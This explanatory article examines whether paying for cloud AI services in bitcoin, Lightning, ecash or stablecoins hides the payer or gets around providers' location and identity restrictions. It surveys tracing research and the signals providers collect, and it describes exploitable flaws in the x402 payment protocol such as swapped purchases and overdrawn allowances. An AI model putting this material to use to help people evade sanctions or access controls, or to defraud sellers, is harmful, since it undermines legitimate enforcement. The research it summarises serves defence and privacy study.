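# Paying for AI Services Anonymously with Bitcoin, and Whether Cryptocurrency Lets Users Evade Access Restrictions

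## How people pay for and reach a cloud AI service

Most people who use a leading AI model reach it over the internet rather than running their own copy. The model runs in data centres that its developer owns or rents. Some customers use a website or app such as ChatGPT. Others use an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The company that runs the model is called the provider. Two of the largest providers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

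Every answer comes from the provider's machines, so the provider can choose whom to serve and can keep a record of each request. Bitcoin, a digital currency that people can hold and send without a bank, seems useful both to customers who would rather leave no record with their name on it and to people the provider has decided not to serve. How well it works for either group depends largely on what the provider learns about them from sources other than the payment.

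### From sign-up to answer

When a customer creates an account, OpenAI collects a name, contact details, login credentials and date of birth, and it later adds payment information and a transaction history, according to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026). At sign-up the provider has little beyond what the customer typed, and an email address proves only that someone controls a mailbox. Some chatbots can be used without an account. *ProxyGPT* (Pham, Sheffey and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) reports that of ten popular chatbots checked in May 2025, DeepSeek, Claude and Poe always required a login. The other seven, including ChatGPT, didn't, but they reserved some functions for people who logged in.

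A phone number is harder to get than an email address. Anthropic requires every new user to provide one from a supported location and allows at most three accounts per number, to prevent spam and abuse, according to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*. OpenAI generally doesn't ask ChatGPT users for a number but requires one before issuing a first API key, according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* Neither company accepts landlines or VoIP numbers, which run over the internet instead of a mobile network; OpenAI associates them with fraud. Through verification, the provider learns a country code and a number the user can answer. Many countries also require mobile operators to register SIM card buyers, so an investigator who has the number can ask the operator for a name.

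The customer next provides a bank card, which for most customers is the strongest link to a legal identity. They enter the card number and billing address, and the bank may ask the cardholder to approve the charge in its app. OpenAI accepts only cards from banks in countries it supports and refuses prepaid cards for API credits, according to OpenAI's *Why was my credit card declined?*. Anthropic wants the billing address to match the card's country of origin, according to Anthropic's *Why was my card declined?*. On plans that customers buy for themselves, Anthropic copies the billing address from the payment method. Neither company sees the bank's file on the customer, and both say they do not get detailed reasons when a bank declines a charge. They do have card details that can be traced to a bank that has already checked who the customer is.

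OpenAI accepts cards for ChatGPT subscriptions, as well as Pix in Brazil, GCash in the Philippines, UPI in India and several other local systems. Its list of payment methods does not include cryptocurrency.

API customers usually pay in advance. According to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*, most organisations buy credits that expire after a year, and the company deducts the cost of each successful request from the balance. A single purchase can therefore cover thousands of requests made weeks later by several people. The payment can still be linked to those requests because the credits and the requests belong to the same account.

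A request to OpenAI comes from an IP address, the number used to route the reply, and OpenAI uses that address to work out the general area the device is in. OpenAI also receives the time, time zone, browser, operating system, and device identifiers. People can replace their IP address with another by using a virtual private network or Tor, which passes traffic through several relays, but this doesn't change their account.

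A program using the API also has to send a key, a long secret string, with every request. Anthropic's *Authentication* describes several kinds. A personal key acts as one user, with that user's permissions. A service account key acts as a workload that the organisation has named, such as an automated test system. Older workspace keys are not tied to a particular user or workload, but they still belong to one customer's workspace. With any of these keys, the provider can group all the requests that carry the same key, even if they come from different addresses and however the customer bought the credits. But the provider cannot tell from the key whether a request came from its owner or from a colleague or thief who copied it.

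The prompt may reveal more about the user than any of this, for example if it includes a CV or a contract with names in it. Pham and colleagues designed a system to hide users from chatbot providers, but they state that it does not protect people who identify themselves in what they write.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or needed to prevent harm. These logs can include prompts, responses and results from classifiers, which automatically check for misuse. Customers who want an exemption must apply for one. Anthropic generally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but it can keep flagged material for two years and the safety scores for seven years, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models, the Mythos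 class, for 30 days on every platform that offers them, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

For about a month, a provider can ordinarily link a prompt to an account, a card and a network address. OpenAI may pass personal data to government authorities when the law requires it, and it keeps some payment records for accounting and disputes even after a user asks it to delete their data.

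### Four questions in the word "anonymous"

People who say they want to use a model anonymously may mean quite different things. Anonymous use involves at least four questions, and paying with bitcoin is much more relevant to some than to others.

| Question | What usually gives the answer | What changes if the customer pays in bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | Card, billing address, bank | The card and bank drop out; a public record of the payment takes their place |
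| Where did the request come from? | IP address, time zone | Nothing |
| Who is using the service? | Account, phone number, API key, device, the text of prompts | Nothing, unless the provider also stops asking for these |
| Is that person allowed to use it? | Location, the card's country, age or identity checks, past conduct | One clue disappears: the card's country |

OpenAI's gift cards let one person pay for another's use of the service without any cryptocurrency. A shopper in the United States can buy a card worth between $15 and $250 from a retailer and give it to someone else. OpenAI then credits the balance to the recipient's account, and at some checkouts the recipient doesn't need to add a payment card. The recipient must still sign in, be in the United States and have an account that OpenAI bills in dollars. The gift card doesn't hide where the recipient's requests come from or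 whether the recipient is allowed to use the service.

Identifying a customer is also different from establishing that they are allowed to use the service. Anthropic serves only people who are physically in a supported location, so someone elsewhere is excluded even if they send a passport and full address. A provider could in principle confirm that a customer is an adult in a permitted country without learning their name.

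Anonymity is also a matter of degree. An account under an invented name is pseudonymous: its owner's actions all hang on one persistent label, and anyone who ties that label to a person gets the whole history. Two actions are unlinkable when an observer cannot tell that the same person took both, which is a much stronger condition. Pham and colleagues use a standard measure of how well hidden the sender of a single request is. Suppose an observer suspects n people and gives person i the probability pᵢ of being the sender. The degree of anonymity is then

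d = (−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ) / log₂ n

With four equally likely suspects, d is 1, and the observer can only guess. If one suspect has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, d falls to about 0.12. (The paper's text reverses the two ends of the scale, but its formula shows the correct order.) A time zone or billing country doesn't identify anyone on its own, but each changes the probabilities. Avoiding card payment does little to hide a user whom the other clues have already singled out.

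### What bitcoin is

Bitcoin began in January 2009, a few months after someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published its design. Thousands of computers around the world, rather than a bank, keep the records. Each stores a copy of the same ledger, which lists every bitcoin transaction ever made and which anyone can read.

The ledger lists addresses where a bank's records would list names. An address is a string of letters and digits that a user's software computes from a secret number called a private key. Whoever has the private key can spend the money at that address, and one person can create as many addresses as they like. A wallet is the software or device that manages the keys. To pay someone, a user has the wallet sign a message that moves an amount from one address to another. Computers on the network check the signature and confirm that the payer has not already spent the money.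 Roughly every ten minutes, one of them adds a batch of new transactions, called a block, to the ledger.

None of this requires anyone to give a name, but the record is permanent and public. Bitcoin is therefore pseudonymous in the sense above, and someone who connects an address to a person can read that address's payments from years back.

The connection often exists from the start, because most people get their bitcoin from an exchange, a company that swaps ordinary money for cryptocurrency. In most large economies, exchanges have to check their customers' identities much as banks do. If a customer sends bitcoin straight from an exchange to an AI service, the exchange has the customer's name, the service has a record of the account, and the transaction appears on the public ledger. The service alone may not know who paid, but an investigator who can question both companies can probably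 find out.

Engineers have built other systems to narrow this gap, including Lightning and ecash. Lightning settles small bitcoin payments without writing each one to the ledger. Ecash uses blind signatures so that the issuer of a token cannot recognise it when someone spends it.

### Identity checks and the reasons for excluding people

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to establish who its customers are before or while serving them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, trace the practice to banking. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records to help the government trace illicit money, and the Patriot Act of 2001 led to rules requiring them to verify the identity of anyone who opens an account. A bank typically takes a name, date of birth, address and identification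 number and checks them against documents and government lists. These checks are meant to stop criminals, terrorists and people under sanctions from moving money under false names.

Egan and Heim wanted to apply this to companies that rent out computing power. In 2023, American cloud companies did not have to verify their customers before giving them access to advanced AI computing. The United States had restricted exports of the best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them over the internet. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on such rentals. They saw an advantage in renting over selling, since a cloud company can see how much computing each customer uses and cut a customer off at any time, while a seller cannot recall a chip once it has left the country.

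Their proposal covered customers who use enough computing to train a frontier model, not everyday users of finished models. Asking chatbot subscribers for identity documents goes much further, but providers have begun to do it in some cases. Anthropic told consumer users in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that from 8 July 2026 it may ask them to confirm their age or identity. The company had already begun such checks for certain capabilities, and TechRadar reported in April that they could involve a government photo ID and a live selfie.

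An identity check establishes who someone is, and an access restriction is a rule that excludes some people based on location, nationality, ownership, age, past conduct or the capability they seek. Providers' reasons for these rules include complying with sanctions and export controls, protecting national security, stopping spam and payment fraud, and keeping young children off services meant for older users. On national security, Egan and Heim worried about rival militaries and about models that might help amateurs design biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

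To enforce a restriction, a provider needs evidence about the customer, and the payment supplies some of it. OpenAI warns that it may block the accounts of people who use ChatGPT or its API from an unsupported country, or who offer access to others there. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* says that customers *will* be blocked if they use a payment method from outside the supported list. The card therefore also serves as a rough check on where the customer is based, so a payment method that isn't tied to a country matters even to people with no particular interest in privacy.

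### Who wants to pay this way

An eligible user may want privacy. Pham and colleagues argue that anonymous access lets people express ideas without fear of judgement, surveillance or retaliation, which matters most to marginalised groups. Someone asking about an illness or an abusive employer breaks no rule, but would not want the provider, or anyone who later obtains its logs, to be able to link their name to the question. Hiding the card does little for this person if the account carries the same name.

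An excluded user wants access, and anonymity is only a means to it. They may not mind the provider knowing a lot about them, as long as it does not learn the one fact that disqualifies them, such as the country they live in.

Other people only want to pay but have no usable bank card. In *How to pay for Open AI api in India via UPI*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user couldn't find a way to buy API access with UPI, the bank-transfer system that even street vendors in India accept. Another wrote that neither of their two Visa cards worked. OpenAI now takes UPI for two of its ChatGPT plans, but it still sells API credits only in dollars. Customers who own a card but dislike leaving its number with a website fall somewhere between this group and the privacy-seekers. That complaint is behind a forum post titled *Request for prepaid gift cards or credit-based ChatGPT subscriptions*.

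Local payment systems help people without cards but don't provide anonymity. Combining private payment with a reliable location check would serve eligible users who want privacy and block users in restricted locations. But a provider can't tell from a bitcoin payment alone which kind of user sent it, so a provider that accepts bitcoin needs other evidence of where its users are.

The remaining questions are whether someone can pay for and use a cloud AI service without the provider or an investigator being able to identify them, and whether paying in cryptocurrency gets people past the restrictions meant to keep them out.

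## How anonymous a payment in bitcoin, Lightning, ecash or stablecoins is

Cryptocurrency payments differ widely in who can see them. A bitcoin transaction publishes almost everything except the payer's name. Stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to a currency (usually the dollar), are about as visible as bitcoin. An ecash payment can hide the payer even from the company that issued the money. Lightning is more private than bitcoin but less private than ecash. The table assumes a customer who takes no special precautions.

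| Payment | What the seller sees | What an intermediary sees | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin on the ledger | The paying addresses and their history | An exchange sees its customer's name and the address it paid out to | Every address and amount |
| Lightning | The amount and the last node on the route | Each node sees its two neighbours on the route and the amount | Public channels, but normally not payments |
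| Ecash | A valid token and its value | The issuer sees withdrawals and deposits but cannot match them | Nothing on a public ledger |
| Stablecoin | The paying address and its history | An exchange sees a name; the issuer can freeze the address | Every address and amount |

### Bitcoin on the public ledger

When a customer pays for AI access in bitcoin, the seller's software normally creates a new address for the order, so the seller knows which account to credit. The seller can also see which addresses the money came from and look up their earlier payments. The customer can follow the money after the seller moves it. An outsider can read the same transaction but doesn't know that one side is an AI company, unless somebody has labelled the company's addresses.

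People can use a new address for every payment, but their wallets leave clues that let others reconstruct much of their payment history by working out which addresses belong to the same person. Analysts call this address clustering. A wallet holds bitcoin in separate amounts, one for each payment it has received, and has to spend each amount whole. Suppose a customer has 0.003 bitcoin at address A and 0.004 at address B, and owes a seller 0.005. The wallet combines the two amounts, sends 0.005 to the seller and returns the remaining 0.002, less a fee, to a new address C as change. Anyone reading the ledger can guess that one person holds the keys to A and B, since both keys had to sign. If the reader can also tell which payment is the change, they can link C to A and B. If the customer later spends from C and another address D together, the reader can link D too.

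Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues (2013), in *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, showed how much a small team could learn from these clues. They downloaded the ledger as of 13 April 2013, with about 16 million transactions and 12 million addresses. They then opened accounts at 18 trading exchanges and ten wallet services, mined bitcoin with 11 groups of miners, gambled, and bought coffee, silver quarters and a used CD. Each dealing with a service revealed one or more of its addresses. After 344 transactions, they had labelled 1,070 addresses by hand.

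Grouping the addresses that people had spent together reduced the 12 million to about 5.6 million clusters. The change rule was riskier. Its first version identified over 4 million change addresses, but 13% of them later received money again, which a one-time change address should not do. Many of these were false alarms caused by a gambling site that paid winnings back to the sending address. After the team allowed for that and waited a week before labelling an address as change, the estimated error rate fell to 0.17%.

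Even that was too high. The rule still wrongly grouped Mt. Gox (then a major exchange), the drug market Silk Road and several other companies into one cluster of 1.6 million addresses, because a single wrong link can join two large groups. With stricter exclusions, the team found about 3.4 million clusters. They named 2,197 of these, covering over 1.8 million addresses, using their own labels and others from forums and public lists.

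Those names mostly belonged to companies. An investigator usually needs an exchange's help to identify a private customer. If the customer withdrew bitcoin from an exchange to address A, the exchange can name A's owner. That identifies the owner of the whole cluster, and so links the customer to purchases from B, C and D that didn't involve the exchange. Meiklejohn and colleagues argued that an agency with subpoena power would be well placed to work out who was paying whom, because so much money passed through a few exchanges.

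The police use clustering widely, but until recently researchers had seldom checked it against reliable data. Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, tested the spent-together rule on address lists that European crypto companies had to report by law. Among the reported addresses, the rule never merged two companies and found 71% of the pairs that belonged together, although one large company accounted for much of that. The results were worse when the team counted all the other addresses that the rule had placed in the same clusters. Precision (the share of grouped addresses that belong together) was then 0.36, and recall (the share of a company's addresses that the grouping recovers) was 0.44. For some companies the rule failed almost completely, and the team warns prosecutors and judges to take this into account.

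Commercial tracing firms add their own labels and checks. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared the labels of the market leader, Chainalysis, with records that police had seized from three criminal services. Fewer than 0.5% of Chainalysis's attributions to these services were wrong, but its accuracy ranged from about 25% to 95% because it could miss most of a service's activity.

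Some users combine their payments with other people's in a single transaction, called a CoinJoin, so that the spent-together rule gives the wrong answer. Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis (2026), in *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks*, found that standard clustering wrongly merged every pair of users they tested in 500 of these transactions. A neural network trained on other CoinJoins kept up to 63% of the pairs apart. However, analysts can recognise most CoinJoins on the ledger, so users may hide the link between two payments but still reveal that they tried to hide it.

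On ordinary transactions with known owners, the same team's method raised balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on pairs that belong together and pairs that don't) from 59.2% to 67.6%. It made fewer false merges but missed more true ones. All these tests used companies and other organisations, whose wallets are much busier than a private customer's, so they don't measure the odds of tracing one person who bought AI credits. Later methods may also trace payments that today's methods can't.

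A payer can leak information through the network as well as the ledger. A wallet announces each transaction over the internet, and the first computer to announce it is probably the payer's. *On the Anonymity of Peer-To-Peer Network Anonymity Schemes Used by Cryptocurrencies* (Sharma, Gosain and Diaz, 2022) describes earlier attacks in which an observer connected to every bitcoin node, noted the timing of announcements and matched payers to IP addresses with up to 30% accuracy. Bitcoin's developers responded by adding random delays, but later researchers found that these gave little protection.

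### Lightning

Lightning keeps most payments off the ledger. Two parties open a channel by locking bitcoin in an address that they can only spend from together. Suppose a customer opens one with 100,000 satoshis (a satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin). After the customer pays 30,000 to the other side, the two sign a new division of the money, 70,000 and 30,000, without publishing it. They can repeat this thousands of times, and only the opening and closing of the channel go on the ledger.

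Few customers have a channel with the company they want to pay, so the payment usually travels through other people's channels. *An Empirical Analysis of Privacy in the Lightning Network* (Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues, 2020) describes how this works. The seller's software generates a random secret and puts its hash in an invoice, along with the price. A hash is a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly turn back into the secret. The payer's wallet then chooses the whole route and uses onion routing, which wraps the instructions in layers of encryption so that each node can open only its own layer, which identifies the next node. Each node promises to pay the next one if that node produces the secret before a deadline. When the promises reach the seller, it reveals the secret to collect its money, and the secret passes back along the route and settles every promise.

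An intermediary therefore knows its two neighbours and the amount, but isn't told whether either neighbour is the payer or the seller. The seller knows the amount and the last node before its own. The payer knows the entire route.

Lightning hides the sender better than the receiver because the sender's wallet must know where the receiver's node is to choose a route, while the receiver never needs to know where the sender's node is. The receiver's node also has a lasting public key and usually has channels that anyone can look up. Newer Lightning software offers blinded paths, in which the receiver encrypts the last part of the route so that the sender can't read it. The imbalance suits someone buying AI access, since the customer is the sender and the company usually isn't trying to hide.

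How well the sender is hidden from intermediaries depends on the length of the route. Kappos and colleagues considered an intermediary that uses the simplest possible method and always guesses that the node before it started the payment. Let ℓ be the number of nodes on the route, including the sender and receiver. If ℓ is 3, there is only one intermediary and the guess is always right. On a longer route there are ℓ − 2 intermediaries, and if ours is equally likely to be any of them, its guess is right one time in ℓ − 2. The overall chance of success is

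P(correct) = Σ P(route has ℓ nodes) / (ℓ − 2), summed over ℓ from 3 to 20.

They then simulated payments on a copy of the public network from September 2020. The share of payments with a single intermediary was 15% with settings chosen to make routes long and 57% with settings chosen to make them short. The guess is right at least that often when a payment succeeds. Failed payments reveal more, because an intermediary that forwarded one and saw it fail further along can rule out the next node as the receiver. In the most revealing simulation, the guess was right at least 83% of the time.

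The intermediary can't be sure which of its guesses are right. *A Cryptoeconomic Traffic Analysis of Bitcoin's Lightning Network* (2019) calls this plausible deniability, because the sender can always claim that the payment came from a neighbour. The claim isn't very convincing when the sender's node has only one or two channels.

Sharma and colleagues assumed a more skilled attacker. Wallets look for cheap routes on a map that every node shares, so an attacker can work out which route each possible sender would have taken and rule out those whose payments would not have passed through the two neighbours it saw. The team measured the remaining uncertainty with the sum used in the degree of anonymity, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where 0 means one certain suspect and 3 means the equivalent of eight equally likely ones. They found that if the best-connected 1% of nodes, about 100 at the time, worked together,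 they would see about 99% of payments and identify the sender of roughly half with certainty. They also found that anonymity had declined as the network grew.

An observer who could watch all the traffic between nodes could tell where a payment started without running any nodes, because a node that sends a payment without having just received one must be the source.

Both results come from simulations, and real wallets don't always take the cheapest route. The node they identify may also still need to be connected to a person, and the bitcoin ledger can help with that. Kappos and colleagues followed the bitcoin that opened and closed public channels and found 27,183 transactions that appeared to open unannounced channels. They identified one of the two nodes in 79% of these and both in 7.5%. If the bitcoin for a channel came straight from an exchange, the exchange knows whose it was.

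They also showed that outsiders can discover the balances inside a channel, which are supposed to be secret. An attacker sends fake payments of different sizes through the channel and notes which ones get through. On a test version of the network, they found the balances of 568 of the 1,017 channels they tried. Someone who did this repeatedly across the network could infer payments from changes in the balances.

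Many customers use a company's app instead of running their own node. The company holds their bitcoin and sees every payment and where it went, much as a bank would. Others keep their own keys but have a channel with only one company. That company can tell that their payments start with them, because a phone wallet doesn't normally forward other people's payments. In both cases the company knows who paid, even if the AI seller doesn't.

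### Ecash and the blind signature

An ecash customer pays an issuer for digital tokens, which a seller can later redeem with the issuer. The issuer signs each token to show that it is genuine. With an ordinary signature, it could record the tokens it signed and recognise them when they came back. David Chaum, an American cryptographer, solved this problem in the early 1980s with the blind signature. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Privacy-Preserving Digital Payment Systems* (Nardelli, De Sclavis and Iezzi, 2025) describes it as a valid signature that the signer makes without learning the content of the message.

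Chaum's version uses RSA, a common signature scheme that works with remainders. In this toy example, every result is the remainder after division by n = 33. The issuer publishes n and e = 3, which anyone can use to check a signature, and keeps the signing number d = 7 secret. Raising a number to the power 3 and then raising the result to the power 7 gives back the original number.

1. The customer's wallet chooses a token number, 5, and a random blinding factor, 2. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends the 7 to the issuer.
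2. The issuer charges the customer and signs the 7 by raising it to the power 7. The result is 823,543, which leaves 28. It sends back the 28.
3. The wallet divides 28 by the blinding factor and gets 14. This is the issuer's signature on 5, although the issuer has never seen either number.
4. The customer gives the seller 5 and 14. The seller checks that 14³ = 2,744 leaves 5, so the token is genuine.
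5. The seller passes the token to the issuer, which makes sure that nobody has spent number 5 before, adds it to a list of spent tokens and pays the seller.

The division works because the issuer signed the product 5 × 2³. Signing 2³ gives back 2, so the issuer's answer is 2 times the true signature on 5.

The issuer now has two records, a withdrawal showing 7 and 28, and a deposit showing 5 and 14. It might notice that a blinding factor of 2 would connect them. But the 7 could equally have come from token number 2 with a factor of 26, or from token number 14 with a factor of 8. For every possible token number, exactly one factor gives 7, so the issuer can connect this withdrawal to any deposit equally well. No amount of computing power would tell it which one is right. (Real issuers use an n hundreds of digits long, and wallets hash the token number before blinding it, which stops people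 from combining old signatures into new ones.)

Cashu, an open-source ecash system for bitcoin, does the same thing with elliptic curves. Its issuers are called mints. The wallet turns a secret into a point Y on the curve and adds a random multiple r of a fixed public point G. The mint multiplies the sum by its secret number k. The wallet then removes the blinding using the mint's public key, kG:

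k(Y + rG) − r(kG) = kY

The mint later recognises kY as its own signature but can't tell which customer it signed for. Checking the signature requires k, so the seller has to send the token to the mint to verify it.

A blind signature protects a customer's anonymity only if other customers could plausibly have made the same payment. If a mint has three customers and one of them withdraws an unusual amount a minute before a seller deposits the same amount, the mint can guess who paid. A dishonest mint could also sign each customer's tokens with a different key and later use the keys to tell whose tokens were spent, so a wallet needs assurance that every customer gets the same key. The mint also sees how customers put money in, which many do over Lightning, with the traces that leaves.

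Cashu users must also trust the mint with their money. The mint holds the bitcoin and gives users signed tokens that it promises to redeem. If the operator disappears with the funds, gets hacked or issues more tokens than it can redeem, a valid signature doesn't guarantee that users will get their money back. The privacy that hides customers also makes it harder for them to check how many tokens are in circulation. Users can limit their losses by keeping only a few dollars at a mint.

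Strong payer privacy has drawn criticism since the 1990s. Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues (2026) recount in *Track me if you can* that von Solms and Naccache showed how blind signatures could protect an extortionist, who could demand payment in tokens that nobody could later recognise. Other cryptographers responded with "fair" ecash, in which appointed trustees can remove the anonymity of a payment. Fair ecash limits who can trace payments but not how far they can trace them. Amores-Sesar and colleagues propose a trace that expires after a fixed number of payments and that even the authorities can't extend. Unlike Cashu, their scheme is meant for regulated systems where every user has registered under a real name.

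Breaking the mathematics behind these systems would not necessarily expose their past users. Someone who broke an issuer's signature scheme could forge tokens and spend the money that backs them. In the toy example, anyone can forge tokens because it is easy to factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret 7.

Someone who could forge ecash tokens still couldn't match old tokens to old withdrawals. A random blinding factor hides the connection, and if the wallet chose that factor truly at random, no amount of computing power would undo the blinding. Lightning is more exposed because it hides routes with encryption. Someone who had stored the packets and later learned to break that encryption could find out who had paid.

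### Stablecoins and the power to freeze

Most stablecoin payments take place on public ledgers such as Ethereum, Solana and Base, where anyone can see both addresses, the amount and the time. These payments are often easier to trace than bitcoin payments because people tend to use one address for everything, so there is less need to cluster addresses. A seller who receives one payment can look up the customer's balance and past transfers. As with bitcoin, the customer's name usually comes from the exchange where they bought the tokens.

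Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, and Tether, which issues USDT, can also freeze tokens they have already sold by adding an address to a blocklist in the token's software. A blocked USDC address cannot send or receive USDC. Tether can also destroy the tokens at an address it has frozen. Neither company needs to know who owns an address to block it, and both have frozen funds at the request of the police. Bitcoin has no issuer with this power, although an exchange can lock its own customers' accounts.

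A freeze could block a buyer's next payment for AI access but wouldn't undo one that has already gone through. Freezes matter more to sellers, who may be holding a lot of customers' money at one address. A stablecoin gives a customer little privacy beyond not having to use a card. Its main attractions are that its price is steady and software can easily pay with it.

### Payment in place of an account

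Software can now pay for a single request without opening an account. Web standards have long included a reply numbered 402, "Payment Required", which hardly anyone used. In the newer systems, a program sends a server a request and gets a 402 reply with a price and payment instructions. It pays, sends the request again with proof of payment, and receives the answer. A customer can use an AI model this way without a password or an email address.

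L402, from the company Lightning Labs, does this over Lightning. The server replies with an invoice and an access token tied to it. When the program pays, it learns the secret that settles the invoice, which together with the token proves that it has paid. The seller sees no bank details or ledger address. But if the program uses the same token for a hundred requests, the seller can tell that they all came from the same customer, as it could with an API key.

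Coinbase, an American exchange, introduced the x402 payment protocol in May 2025. The paying program signs an authorisation to transfer a stablecoin from its address, and the server passes this to a company called a facilitator, which checks the signature and balance, then carries out the transfer. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at about 130 million transactions by May 2026, although monthly use had fallen since late 2025. The stablecoin USDC made up 98.8% of x402's dollar volume on Ethereum-type ledgers.

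This is weak privacy for AI use. The customer avoids giving a name, but each payment shows the seller the customer's address and appears on a ledger that anyone can read, unlike the records of a private account. If the customer pays separately for every question, the ledger shows when each payment was made, but not what was asked. The facilitator sees the payments too, and Ling and colleagues found that a single operator handled them for 195 of the 263 active sellers on Base.

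Their study is about whether sellers get paid, and it found five types of flaw:

- **Swapped purchases.** The signature covers the price and the seller but not the item. In 100 out of 100 trials, a payment for one item unlocked another at the same price. None of Coinbase's four official software kits checked for this properly.
- **Double delivery.** The server checks a payment before the ledger has recorded it. When the team sent 20 copies of a request at once, the server delivered twice for a single payment in 6% of rounds.
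- **Overdrawn allowances.** The cost of an AI answer depends on its length, so some sellers accept a spending limit and collect afterwards. With a limit of one cent, the team sent 50 requests together and got 50 answers, of which only four were paid for.
- **Blocked collection.** One system could answer requests faster than it could collect the money. It delivered all 50 answers in a burst and collected payment for five.
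- **Hidden work.** Reasoning models generate text that the customer never sees but that costs the seller money to produce.

Better software can fix or reduce most of these, and the team proposed a remedy for each. The last is harder to fix because it follows from the way sellers set their prices. If two answers look the same to the customer but cost the seller $1 and $9 to produce, a seller who charges by what is visible must ask the same price for both. At $1 it loses heavily on the expensive answer, and at $9 it charges nine times the cost of the cheap one. The best compromise is $3, which is three times too much for one and three times too little for the other. Ling and colleagues proved that if an input can make a model produce up to Θ hidden tokens for every visible one, any price based on visible output alone will be too high or too low by a factor of at least √(1 + Θ). In this example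 Θ is 8, which gives the factor of three.

They projected that an attacker could make the work cost between 35 and 3,213 times what the price assumed, depending on the model. The figures are rough because providers don't reveal how much hidden text their models produce. The team's defences cut the cost of reasoning per request by 47% and added 2.8% overhead.

A provider with ordinary accounts has other ways to deal with such customers, such as charging the card on file, or closing the account and requiring a new phone number before they return. A seller who knows only a wallet address can block it, but the customer can create another in seconds, so the seller's safest course is to collect enough money before starting the work.

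## What anonymising networks hide and what still identifies a user

A customer who pays an AI company from a wallet with no name attached still has to connect to the company's server, and that connection carries an IP address. Customers can have payment anonymity, which hides who paid, without network anonymity, which hides where a request came from, or the reverse.

A customer who buys AI credits with bitcoin gives the AI provider no card or billing address, but if they use an ordinary home connection, the provider sees the home's IP address with every request. The customer's internet company normally knows which household had that IP address at the time, and the police can ask it for the subscriber's name.

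The payment may also reveal the customer's IP address if they run a bitcoin node at home. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deanonymizing Bitcoin Transactions via Network Traffic Analysis with Semi-supervised Learning*, connected probe computers to a node and counted how many neighbours it announced each transaction to. A node announces a transaction to more neighbours when the transaction is its own than when it is relaying someone else's. A model trained on this difference identified the node's own transactions with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 being perfect) of 0.50 to 0.74, depending on how many of the node's connections the team controlled. The method only works on nodes that accept connections from strangers. Most people use a light wallet, which sends its transactions to someone else's node.

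Suppose a customer pays by card but connects over Tor. The provider sees the address of a Tor relay, perhaps in another country, and can't tell from it where the customer is. But the provider still has the customer's card details and account, so the customer isn't anonymous to it. Tor does keep the customer's internet company or employer from seeing which AI service they use.

### VPNs, Tor and mix networks

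With a virtual private network (VPN), the customer's device sends its traffic to the VPN company, which forwards it, so the AI provider sees the VPN company's address rather than the customer's. The VPN company can see the customer's address and the sites they visit, although ordinary web encryption keeps it from reading the prompts. The customer has to trust the company not to keep records or hand them over.

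Tor splits this knowledge among three relays, called the guard, the middle and the exit. Like Lightning, it uses onion routing, so each relay gets only the addresses of its neighbours on the route. Only the guard gets the user's address, and only the exit gets the destination's. The AI provider sees the exit's address. *InstantCoFFEA* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tor had about 10,000 relays and 3 million daily users in May 2026.

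Tor's relays pass data on at once so that websites load quickly, so a burst of data going into Tor comes out a moment later with much the same timing. A mix network is slower but hides that pattern. All its messages are the same size, and each relay holds every message for a random time. Users' devices also send a constant stream of dummy messages, called cover traffic, so an observer can't tell when someone is sending a real one.

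| Connection | Address the AI provider sees | Who else could link the user to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The user's own | The user's internet company |
| VPN | The VPN company's | The VPN company |
| Tor | The exit relay's | Someone who watches both ends and compares the traffic |
| Mix network | The last relay's | Someone who controls several parts of the network or watches it for a long time |

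The provider can also refuse connections from Tor and VPNs. Tor publishes a list of its relays because users' software needs it to choose a route, so any website can download the list and block the exit relays. VPN companies don't usually publish their server addresses, but a provider can notice when many accounts share one address. Pham and colleagues noted in May 2025 that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok did not support Tor in their no-login modes. Tor users would have had to sign in to use them. Blocking relays also shuts out people in permitted countries who only want privacy.

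### Matching the traffic at both ends of Tor

Someone who can watch both the user's connection to the guard and the exit's connection to the website can compare the timing and size of the packets on each side, a technique called traffic correlation. Encryption doesn't stop it because the observer doesn't need to read the packets' contents.

Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2018), in *DeepCorr*, trained a neural network to match the two ends of a Tor connection. They recorded both ends of connections to the 50,000 most popular websites, trained the network on half of the recordings and tested it on the rest. DeepCorr learned the particular delays that Tor adds, whereas earlier methods used general-purpose statistics. It worked just as well on websites and relays that weren't in its training data. With about 900 packets (roughly 900 KB) from each connection, its accuracy was 96%, compared with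 4% for the best earlier system, RAPTOR, on the same data.

The 96% comes from a fairly easy test. The team modelled it on RAPTOR's own evaluation, which used only 50 connections, and paired each connection with its single best match. In a larger test, they compared 25,000 connections entering Tor with 25,000 leaving it and let the program flag any number of pairs. Using 300 packets, it flagged about 80% of the true pairs and 0.1% of the false ones. But there were about 625 million false pairs, so those rates mean around 625,000 false alarms and 20,000 correct matches, and only about 3% of the flagged pairs would be right.

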